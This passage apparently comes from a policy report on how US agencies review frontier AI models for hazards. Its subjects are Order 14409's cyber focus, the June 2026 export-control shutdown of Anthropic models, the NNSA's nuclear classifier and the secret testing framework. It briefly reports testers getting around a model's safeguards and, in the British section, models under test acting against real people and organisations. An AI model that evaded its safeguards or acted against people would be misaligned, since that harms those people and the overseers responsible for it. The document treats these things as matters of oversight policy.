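Three bodies lead the scheme in Order 14409: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. Unlike the Treasury, the NSA and CISA are obvious choices for a test of hacking ability. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that much of the government's cyber expertise is outside the Treasury, yet the Treasury also leads the order's clearinghouse for software flaws.

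CSIS suggests two reasons for the Treasury's role, the importance of protecting banks and the energy of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. When Anthropic previewed Mythos in April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. If CSIS is right, the Treasury became responsible for part of this hazard partly because Bessent was alarmed about it early. But the Treasury took on this role after the scare, so it can't explain why officials were looking at hacking in the first place.

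A late change to the order offers a small test of the agency explanation. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that the signed version added the Secretary of Commerce to the May draft's list of officials to consult. The order routes that consultation through NIST, CAISI's parent. Commerce tests models for biological and chemical risks, yet the signed order still selected models by hacking ability alone. However, a consulted department has much less say than a leading one.

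### Loss of control and harmful manipulation

NSM-25 was the closest the United States came to making a federal body responsible for reviewing loss of control. Besides its general reference to autonomy, the memorandum required the institute to test at least two models for the ability to "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and the ability to automate the development of other models that could do so. Now that this text is gone and CAISI's examples don't include autonomy, no federal body has a public assignment to review commercial models for loss of control.

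The administration has responded to recent failures of control mainly by relying on AI companies. ABC News reports that Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under September's voluntary pact, and that officials haven't said how they will monitor it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. The force could take on loss of control, but *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) found that the announcement gave no specific powers, actions or oversight.

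The government never gave any agency a comparable assignment for harmful manipulation. NSM-25 directed the institute to provide guidance on people using models to harass or impersonate individuals, and to give some attention to freedom of expression, but not to test persuasion at scale. Agencies working against foreign propaganda might have taken up the subject, but in 2025 the administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation, arguing that such work led to censorship. CAISI does look for foreign influence in foreign models, and in September 2025 it measured how often models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. No agency is clearly responsible for reviewing an American model that is unusually good at changing voters' minds.

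### The British institute

Britain also replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in 2025, but with a different effect. When the government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it listed four areas for evaluation: abilities that help malicious users, effects on society, the security of AI systems themselves, and loss of control. The first area included cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion and disinformation.

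In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Under the plans announced then, the institute would emphasise chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team with the Home Office would study criminal uses such as fraud and child abuse images. But the research agenda that the institute published a few months later still had sections on autonomous systems and on AI's influence over people, so it remained responsible for loss of control. In July 2026 the institute recorded models under test acting against real people and organisations.

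One possible reason is that the British government built its institute around a technology, whereas the NNSA and CISA each exist to deal with a particular kind of danger. A body that studies frontier models can take on a hazard that no older ministry handles. But the American institute had the same design, and autonomy disappeared from its published list of hazards within two years of its founding. Political choices can remove a hazard from an agency's mandate as easily as add one, so mandates are a weak independent cause of coverage.

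Germany is still deciding which government bodies will handle which AI hazards. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, reports that the decision to create a German institute seems to be mainly about cybersecurity. In the first stage, the federal cybersecurity agency and the network regulator are due to divide "security" and "safety" between them. A state secretary has since spoken of a broader institution.

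### Legal powers without a new statute

An agency might be responsible for a hazard but have no legal authority to inspect an AI model for it. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) ranks the federal statutes that could support a system for tracking and licensing AI by how useful they are likely to be. General economic powers rank highest, especially the Defense Production Act and export controls, while the statutes closest to particular hazards rank near the bottom. The paper rates use of the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids disclosing secret nuclear weapons data, as "somewhat unlikely" without new legislation, and use of the laws on biological weapons, chemical weapons and dangerous pathogens as "unlikely".

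These ratings make sense given the hazard statutes, which, for example, punish people who knowingly help make a weapon or restrict who may handle a pathogen. The statutes don't entitle an agency to examine a general-purpose model in case it might help someone break these laws. The agencies with the longest experience of nuclear and biological danger therefore have little legal advantage in reviewing AI.

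The Defense Production Act is the most disputed of the general powers. It has three parts in force:

- Title I lets the president make companies give priority to defence contracts.
- Title III pays for the production of critical goods.
- Title VII lets the government collect information from industry, and Order 14110 apparently relied on it when it required developers to report test results.

In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that none of these fits a demand to hand over a model for vetting. They read Title VII as a tool for finding weak points in defence supply chains, and they think courts would reject a review system based on emergency economic sanctions or the Communications Act of 1934. Bullock and colleagues take a more favourable view of Title VII and call some public arguments against Biden's use of it legally dubious, but they still conclude that a full licensing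 system would require Congress to act. The disagreement is over how far a power to demand information extends. Test results are plainly information, but a working copy of the model is harder to describe that way.

The law favours cybersecurity over other hazards only after a model has been tested. If Title VII allows the Commerce Department to demand the results of hacking tests, it allows the same for biology tests, and Order 14110 covered both. Ball and Frazier propose that developers voluntarily let CAISI test a model two or three weeks before release and that CAISI warn CISA of any danger. If CISA's director judged that a significant incident was imminent, the agency could draw on an existing fund to help hospitals, utilities and local governments prepare. The fund pays for measures such as malware analysis and network protection, which would be little use against a pathogen.

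### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

The department did not publish its legal reasoning. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely used the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. These rules cover "technology" as well as goods, and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used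 such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time export controls were used to restrict access to an AI model.

Export controls apply only to exports, so they depend on who receives something. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American planning a cyberattack could have kept using Fable, while a Canadian engineer trying to protect a hospital could not. The model would have been equally dangerous in either person's hands. A hazard review would have assessed what the model could do and for whom it would make a difference.

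It is also unclear what the department thought Anthropic was exporting, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities. The first is the model's weights, or trained parameters, which fit the export rules most easily. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign staff. The second is some of the model's outputs, which might count as technology if they helped someone build or use controlled hacking tools. The third and broadest is any use of the model from abroad. Export rules have not traditionally covered remote use of software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend them to it.

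Export rules can address a hazard by restricting sales for a defined purpose, such as developing a weapon. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises BIS for instead cutting off a whole class of users without naming a prohibited use.

The worry behind the order was nevertheless about hacking. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders took a similar view in an open letter. Without a published finding, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

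The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms privately. Throughout this period, the department also had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models through CAISI. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to bar BIS from restricting a model unless CAISI has first issued a written finding. It concedes that companies may share less with a tester whose findings could get their product banned.

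### Whether review was still voluntary

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing scheme because Order 14409 invokes no statute. On this view, developers remained free to refuse a review, and the order's statement that it imposes no licensing requirement merely described the law.

Critics reply that refusing had become too risky. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary scheme was working as compulsory preapproval. It cited the withdrawal of Fable and the government's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the government's case-by-case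 interventions a "shadow AI policy".

Government contracts add to the pressure. An article in Lawfare argues that officials can make a voluntary framework a condition of doing business with the government, without a licensing rule. The June White House memorandum gives this some support because it tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. However, those policies concern the government's own use of AI, not pre-release review.

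Both arguments can be correct, because the legal one is about what a court would uphold and the practical one is about what a company would dare to do. But the practical argument rests on only two developers in one month, and one of them was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. OpenAI might have agreed to a staged release without any pressure. Still, informal pressure matters for coverage because it doesn't depend on a list of hazards. Officials could press a developer about biological weapons without amending the order.

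### Nuclear and biological risks as a test

The agency explanation is weakest for nuclear and biological weapons. Both hazards have established agencies, yet Order 14409 mentions neither hazard, and it doesn't name the Energy Department or the Department of Health and Human Services among the bodies that run or advise the scheme. It allows only for coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate".

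| Hazard | Assignment under NSM-25 | Public assignment in December 2026 | Named in Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | AI Safety Institute; NSA for classified tests | CAISI; NSA | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy, through the NNSA | NNSA, according to Energy's web page | No |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute; shared planning for classified tests | CAISI, with Energy helping to coordinate | No |
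| Loss of control | AI Safety Institute, as "system autonomy" | None found | No |
| Harmful manipulation | None specific | None for American models | No |

General reviews may leave out nuclear weapons because a strong agency is already responsible for them. The NNSA has its own laboratories and secret data, so officials designing a general review can leave the subject to it. NSM-25 did this when it excluded nuclear risk from the institute's testing and named the Energy Department in the same sentence. Order 14409 may follow the same reasoning, though nothing in the order confirms it.

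But a new scheme sometimes covers a hazard that another agency already handles. The order covered cyber, although the NSA and CAISI were already responsible for it. The NSA had a leading role in the new scheme and the NNSA had none, which suggests that a review covers the hazards handled by the agencies that run it. Even this narrower version of the agency explanation doesn't explain why the White House chose those agencies.

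The idea of separate handling fits biology less well. No agency has a role in biology like the NNSA's in nuclear hazards, and the classified work was still at the planning stage in NSM-25. Perhaps officials thought CAISI's agreements were enough for biology, although they wanted more for cyber, which the same agreements covered.

When a separate agency handles a hazard, the general reviewer can still learn the results. Under NSM-25, every agency that tested a model had to send its results to the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules, and the institute would pass warnings of serious danger to the developer. The public text of the memorandum that replaced it contains no such duty. If the NNSA now found that a commercial model gave real help with a nuclear weapon, it could still tell CAISI through TRAINS, but no published rule would require it to.

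## How secrecy and export rules decide what can be tested

The NNSA can judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is correct because it lawfully holds the correct answers. An AI company usually doesn't, so secrecy law largely determines who can meaningfully test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Hacking tests are secret for a different reason, and rules on sharing information with foreigners restrict biological tests.

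### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

Unlike most US government secrets, information about nuclear weapons is classified from the start, without an official having to decide that it should be. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, traces this difference to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, in which Congress kept the strict controls of the wartime Manhattan Project and named the protected material "Restricted Data". The 1954 act, still in force, defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on using that material to produce energy, except what the government has removed from the category.

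Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that Restricted Data, which includes nuclear weapon designs, is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public sources, and the government classified his work. Anyone who communicates or receives Restricted Data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the data will be used that way. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

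In 1979 the Energy Department sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

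A language model also combines scattered public material, so Zhang and Henderson think bomb instructions from a model could well count as Restricted Data. If the model had open weights and anyone could extract the instructions, the weights might be secret as soon as training put the information in them. This is an argument by analogy, but it gives developers a reason to be careful about what they ask their models.

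To mark a model's answers about bomb design, an evaluator needs an answer key, which would be Restricted Data. A company without security clearances and approved facilities cannot lawfully hold one. It could write questions from open textbooks, but those would reveal little about uplift. If the model produced something new, the company's staff might not know whether it would work, and they couldn't simply ask the NNSA, because a yes would disclose a secret.

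Nuclear secrecy may also limit which governments can act. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act could override state AI laws where those laws deal with nuclear information. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The argument seems weaker against California's SB 53, which requires developers to assess and report nuclear risks but doesn't control nuclear information.

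### How Anthropic and the NNSA worked around the problem

In April 2024 the NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret computing environment. NNSA experts tried to make the model reveal information that would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot later covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive.

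After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed company staff to see it. The list let the company spot dangerous questions without knowing the correct answers.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so Anthropic made up the test material, using example prompts from the NNSA to generate more. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. The NNSA compared the classifier's results with the intended labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

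In preliminary tests the classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, and Anthropic began running it on part of Claude's real traffic. It caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. It also wrongly flagged conversations about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

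This work depended on secrecy because only people with clearances could have tested the model properly. Secrecy also limited what the public learned. Anthropic published the classifier's scores but not whether Claude had ever given the NNSA's experts real help. Outsiders therefore know something about how well the safeguard works but almost nothing about how large the danger is.

### What 96% accuracy means when harm is rare

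Besides the overall rate of 96.2%, Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* points out that the classifier missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts.

The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other errors. Its error rate across all prompts was 3.8%, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73). A set of 300 would have held roughly 219 harmful prompts and 81 benign ones.

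Harmful conversations are probably very rare in real use. If, for illustration, one in every 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, a million such conversations would include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier would catch about 95. The number of false alarms would depend on how often it flags benign conversations, and 81 benign prompts are too few to estimate that rate precisely. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign prompts would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting all 81 right.

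| Assumed rate of false alarms | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms per million conversations | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 95 | about 37,000 | 0.3% |

To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 benign prompts without an error. Overall accuracy doesn't help here, because a program that labelled every conversation harmless would catch nobody and still be 99.99% accurate under the same assumption.

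The Middle East conversations show that the real rate of false alarms is above zero, though Anthropic did not give a figure for live traffic. False alarms create little work if the second program clears most of them, but a great deal if people have to read each one. The 94.8% may also be somewhat too high, because Anthropic wrote the test prompts from the NNSA's examples and refined the classifier over several rounds. A real attacker might phrase requests quite differently from the test prompts.

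### The classified hacking test

Companies can lawfully write their own hacking tests, and no law makes the answers secret from the moment they are written. The government chose to make the test in Order 14409 secret. Under the order, officials share their classified assessments with developers only "as appropriate", according to the Federal Register text. A developer can ask whether a model still in development passes the threshold, but it has no right to see how officials reached the answer.

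The order left the framework unclassified, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details. An official told Axios in August 2026 that the government was not going to "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the Trump administration's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the executive branch is choosing, without any oversight from Congress, which products companies can release. The two sides reached an agreement on the documents in September, but the administration then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

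The government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list, which is dated 30 October and includes the framework as a seven-page document. The government gave three grounds for withholding it: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal deliberations and legal advice. The national security exemption applies only to classified information, so the government now treats at least some of the framework as classified. Either officials classified it after August or the earlier remark was loosely worded. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by early November.

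Another 28 records are messages to AI developers about which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, about five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving partners before they had settled the written terms. The list does not show which hazards the framework covers.

### Whether the secrecy is justified

A published test of attack skills would show criminals which techniques the government fears most, and published scores would show them which models to use. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact. Publication could also shorten the head start for defenders that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* treats as the point of the order. Some supporters of stricter review also want reviewers to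 use classified information. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that reviewers should consult intelligence and security agencies because secret information may change whether they judge a model safe to release.

These are good reasons to hide the questions and scores, but weaker reasons to hide the procedure. In an interview for *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". The framework's defenders reply that it is still changing.

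Export rules offer a precedent for publishing a threshold while keeping the assessment secret. They have long stated the encryption key lengths and computer speeds at which they apply, although the government's methods of assessment stayed classified (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). De Mooy wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that trigger an AI review, its time limits and its possible outcomes. Hacking ability, though, is much harder to define as a threshold than a key length. The obvious substitute is the amount of computing used in training, but De Mooy concedes that this is only a rough screen, since later adjustments can make a model more capable without pushing it over the threshold.

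Secrecy also gives some developers an advantage over others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework, but open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Staff from Nvidia, a leading developer of open models, did attend the August meetings, where officials said they might later extend the scheme to open-weight models. A small company could therefore come under rules that it has never read and that its largest competitors helped to shape. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked for the framework to be published.

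The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to check the NSA's work without publishing the test. The Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that this would take extra time and resources. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

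This would probably catch technical mistakes that the NSA missed. But the assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already has contracts with them. Companies outside the scheme would learn nothing more about the test, though published criteria would help customers who want early access.

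### Export rules and biological tests

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so companies can test their own models for dangerous biological knowledge. However, they may need permission to show the results to a foreign colleague.

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes two sets of rules. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which it probably used against Anthropic in June 2026, cover unpublished know-how for producing pathogens such as Nipah virus and toxins such as ricin. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover biological agents modified for military use. Both apply even to sharing information with a foreigner who works in an American office.

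Suppose a Canadian virologist in San Francisco reads the transcripts of a test. What the company must do depends on what the model wrote:

- If the model only repeated published research, neither set of rules applies.
- If it gave unpublished details of how to make ricin, the Commerce Department's rules may apply. They often require no licence for citizens of the Australia Group, 43 members that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons, and Canada belongs to it.
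- If it explained how to turn anthrax into a weapon, the State Department's rules may apply. The company would then need permission, even though Canada is a close ally.

A developer can't be sure in advance whether its model will give an answer that requires export permission. Getting permission can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish their tests in weeks. They can delay the release, use only American testers or risk penalties. Using only Americans excludes many leading specialists. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues cite a paper in *Science*, by researchers working in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, that exposed and helped fix weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders.

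Commerce Department rules forbid American testers to do anything they know "may assist or benefit" the design of biological weapons. A tester who persuades a model to describe such a design, to find out whether it can, might fear breaking these rules. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing is lawful, but want the department to confirm it.

They mainly want both departments to publish guidance on biosecurity testing, guarantee response times for licence requests, and create narrow exemptions for approved organisations. The exemptions could cover only experts from low-risk countries and require staff screening, record-keeping and regular audits. They want similar changes for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests. Companies can already apply for authorisations that last several years, which would help with a stable team but not with an expert they need at short notice.

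The evidence that these rules hinder testing is only suggestive. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation covering all CBRN tests. But Bloomfield and colleagues don't identify any test that a company cancelled, and four leading developers disclosed worrying biological abilities in their models in mid-2025, while the rules were in force. More likely, companies still test but with fewer experts to choose from. Export rules may even encourage testing, because a developer could be responsible for an illegal export if its released model gave controlled information to foreign users.

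### Failures that stay hidden

Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA shows that an agency can help a company guard against nuclear misuse without handing over its secrets, but one success is little evidence of how often this works. Both sides had reason to announce it. If a partnership broke down, or the NNSA found that another company's model gave excellent advice on nuclear bombs, the company and the agency would have little reason to say so, and the public record might not show it.

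Secrecy explains how AI models are tested for nuclear hazards better than it explains which hazards Order 14409 covers. The law makes closed testing almost unavoidable for nuclear hazards, and the NNSA's tests of models are closed. But the order covers hacking through a classified test, so the need for secrecy did not stop its drafters from including a hazard. They could have asked the NNSA to test models for nuclear hazards in the same way. Export rules don't explain why the order omits biological weapons either, since the government could use American testers.

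De Mooy suggests that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These figures would expose some failures without revealing any test questions. However, De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

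## What drafts, lobbying records and trigger events show

Neither secrecy nor the division of work among agencies fully explains why Order 14409 covers only hacking. Successive drafts offer another kind of evidence. If a hazard appears in an early draft and vanishes after companies complain, it is reasonable to suspect lobbying. The drafts provide less evidence about why a hazard was left out if it never appeared in any of them.

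Three sets of rules have left a usable record: Order 14409, the EU's code of practice, and the California and New York laws. In each case, changes to the list of hazards need to be distinguished from changes to duties, penalties, or the companies and models covered, because industry can win large concessions on these without any change to the list.

### Mythos and the first plans for a review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had autonomously found hundreds of software vulnerabilities in critical American systems and devised attacks on them. Several large financial institutions then asked for early access to such models, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. Anthropic didn't release Mythos to the public, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it, so the government couldn't treat the problem as limited to one company.

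Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that by early May the White House was weighing a formal government role in vetting all new AI models before release. A working group of executives and officials would have designed the process. Some officials wanted only first access to new models, with no power to block them. Others wanted to go further, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) notes that administration officials publicly spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

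These accounts describe which models the government might vet, but not which hazards it might test for. Even a review of every new model might have tested only for hacking. The accounts therefore don't show whether officials dropped other hazards in May or never considered them. If officials did narrow the review to cyber hazards, they did so before the earliest text that outsiders have seen.

There is still a good case that Mythos caused the cyber focus. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* attributes the order to growing concern inside the administration that people could use models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 to attack critical infrastructure. The order's remedies, including software patches and early access for defenders, directly address that concern.

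But the people who pushed the order through also had reasons to think about cyber. WIRED names them as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI, which also tests for biological and chemical risks, seems to have been out of favour. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order. In Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne calls the centre's absence from the order "hard to ignore". Mythos probably explains why officials acted in spring 2026 and why they began with hacking, while the choice of agencies may explain why nobody added a second hazard.

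### The May draft and the signed order

Trump was due to sign the order alongside technology executives on 21 May, but called off the signing hours beforehand. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked text in full, so it can be compared line by line with the version in the Federal Register.

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
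| Hazard used to select models | Advanced cyber capabilities | The same |
| Official who designates models | Director of the NSA | The same |
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Licensing | Disclaimed | Disclaimed in the same words |
| Consultation with Commerce | Director of NIST | Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |

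The remaining differences are editorial. The hazard criterion did not change, although Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, calls the May text "broader".

The signed order cut the length of the review from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR, so they got most of the cut they wanted. They got much less of what they wanted on the other terms. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concludes that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who led the opposition, won the delay but lost the larger fight. Cooksey points out that the government still sets the standard for a covered model and still helps choose the trusted partners, both of which industry had complained about.

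### Who asked for what

Sacks's objections are fairly well documented. He reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. Trump made the China argument publicly. None of these objections is about which hazards the review should cover. A technology industry source complained to Axios about the Treasury's leading role, but the complaint was about expertise, and the Treasury kept the role.

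Accounts conflict about who else was involved. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to stop the order, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk called a similar account false and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Gizmodo also mentions a more trivial explanation, that too few chief executives could attend the ceremony.

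The industry was divided. Semafor's source said that OpenAI supported the order, and the Miami Herald lists the company among those in favour of vetting. After the cancellation, executives at several of the largest AI firms told the administration that it couldn't put off a decision forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Outside the industry, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign and wanted more oversight. WIRED reports that Trump finally approved the order because he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window.

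A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with more than the shorter window. The source said he also kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it compulsory, won agreement that it would apply only to advanced models, and joined Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council in pushing for the sentence ruling out mandatory licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and contained that sentence. Sacks may have won those two points earlier, or defended them when opponents tried to reverse them in the last days, or the source may have overstated his role.

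The agreement about advanced models does not appear in the order's text, and the clause on thresholds is identical in both versions. It does appear in a statement quoted by Newsday, in which the White House said the order concerns "cutting-edge cyber models" and is not oversight of all new models. Sacks has said the order should apply to a step-change in hacking ability like Mythos, not to routine updates to existing models. If the NSA shares that understanding, the agreement could matter more than the lost 60 days, because a model the agency never designates gets no review.

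The simplest reading is that Mythos determined which hazard the review would cover, and pressure then changed how long the review would last and how many models it would cover. The two texts fit this reading well. It is weakest for the period before the May draft, because White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans weeks earlier, and the companies could have asked for a narrow list of hazards then. No public account describes such a request, and the companies would have had only a modest motive to make one, because all three already had agreements under which CAISI could test their models for biological risk.

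### The exemption for open-weight models

Neither the May draft nor the signed order excludes open-weight models. The exemption became public in August, when *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported it, citing three people familiar with the framework. Axios added that the framework includes an explicit statement that it does not restrict open models after their release.

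Mitchell reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, met Trump, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before officials presented the framework, but does not say what they discussed. The timing is a reason to suspect lobbying, and Nvidia has an interest in open-weight models because it develops them and sells the chips on which people run them. But Stan describes open-source developers as largely shut out of the preview, which would be odd if they had lobbied successfully, unless Nvidia was speaking for them.

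Officials may also have wanted the exemption for their own reasons. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says officials seem to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Open models trailed the best closed ones in August, so officials may have thought few would meet the threshold anyway.

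A voluntary scheme was never likely to cover Chinese models, but that does not explain why American developers, who could take part, are exempt. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thinks the exemption could end up helping Chinese open-source companies.

The exemption makes little sense on safety grounds. Matthew Ferren, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open-weight models. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

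Officials seem to have had doubts too, since they told companies they might add open models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier capability. Outsiders can't check whether it made the change. Either version would test for the same thing, and the argument has been entirely about which models to include.

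### How the EU code's list of risks changed

The European record is fuller because the Commission published each draft. Independent experts wrote the code, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Their first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks, while the final text, from July 2025, lists four.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
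|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, together with disinformation | Compulsory | Compulsory |
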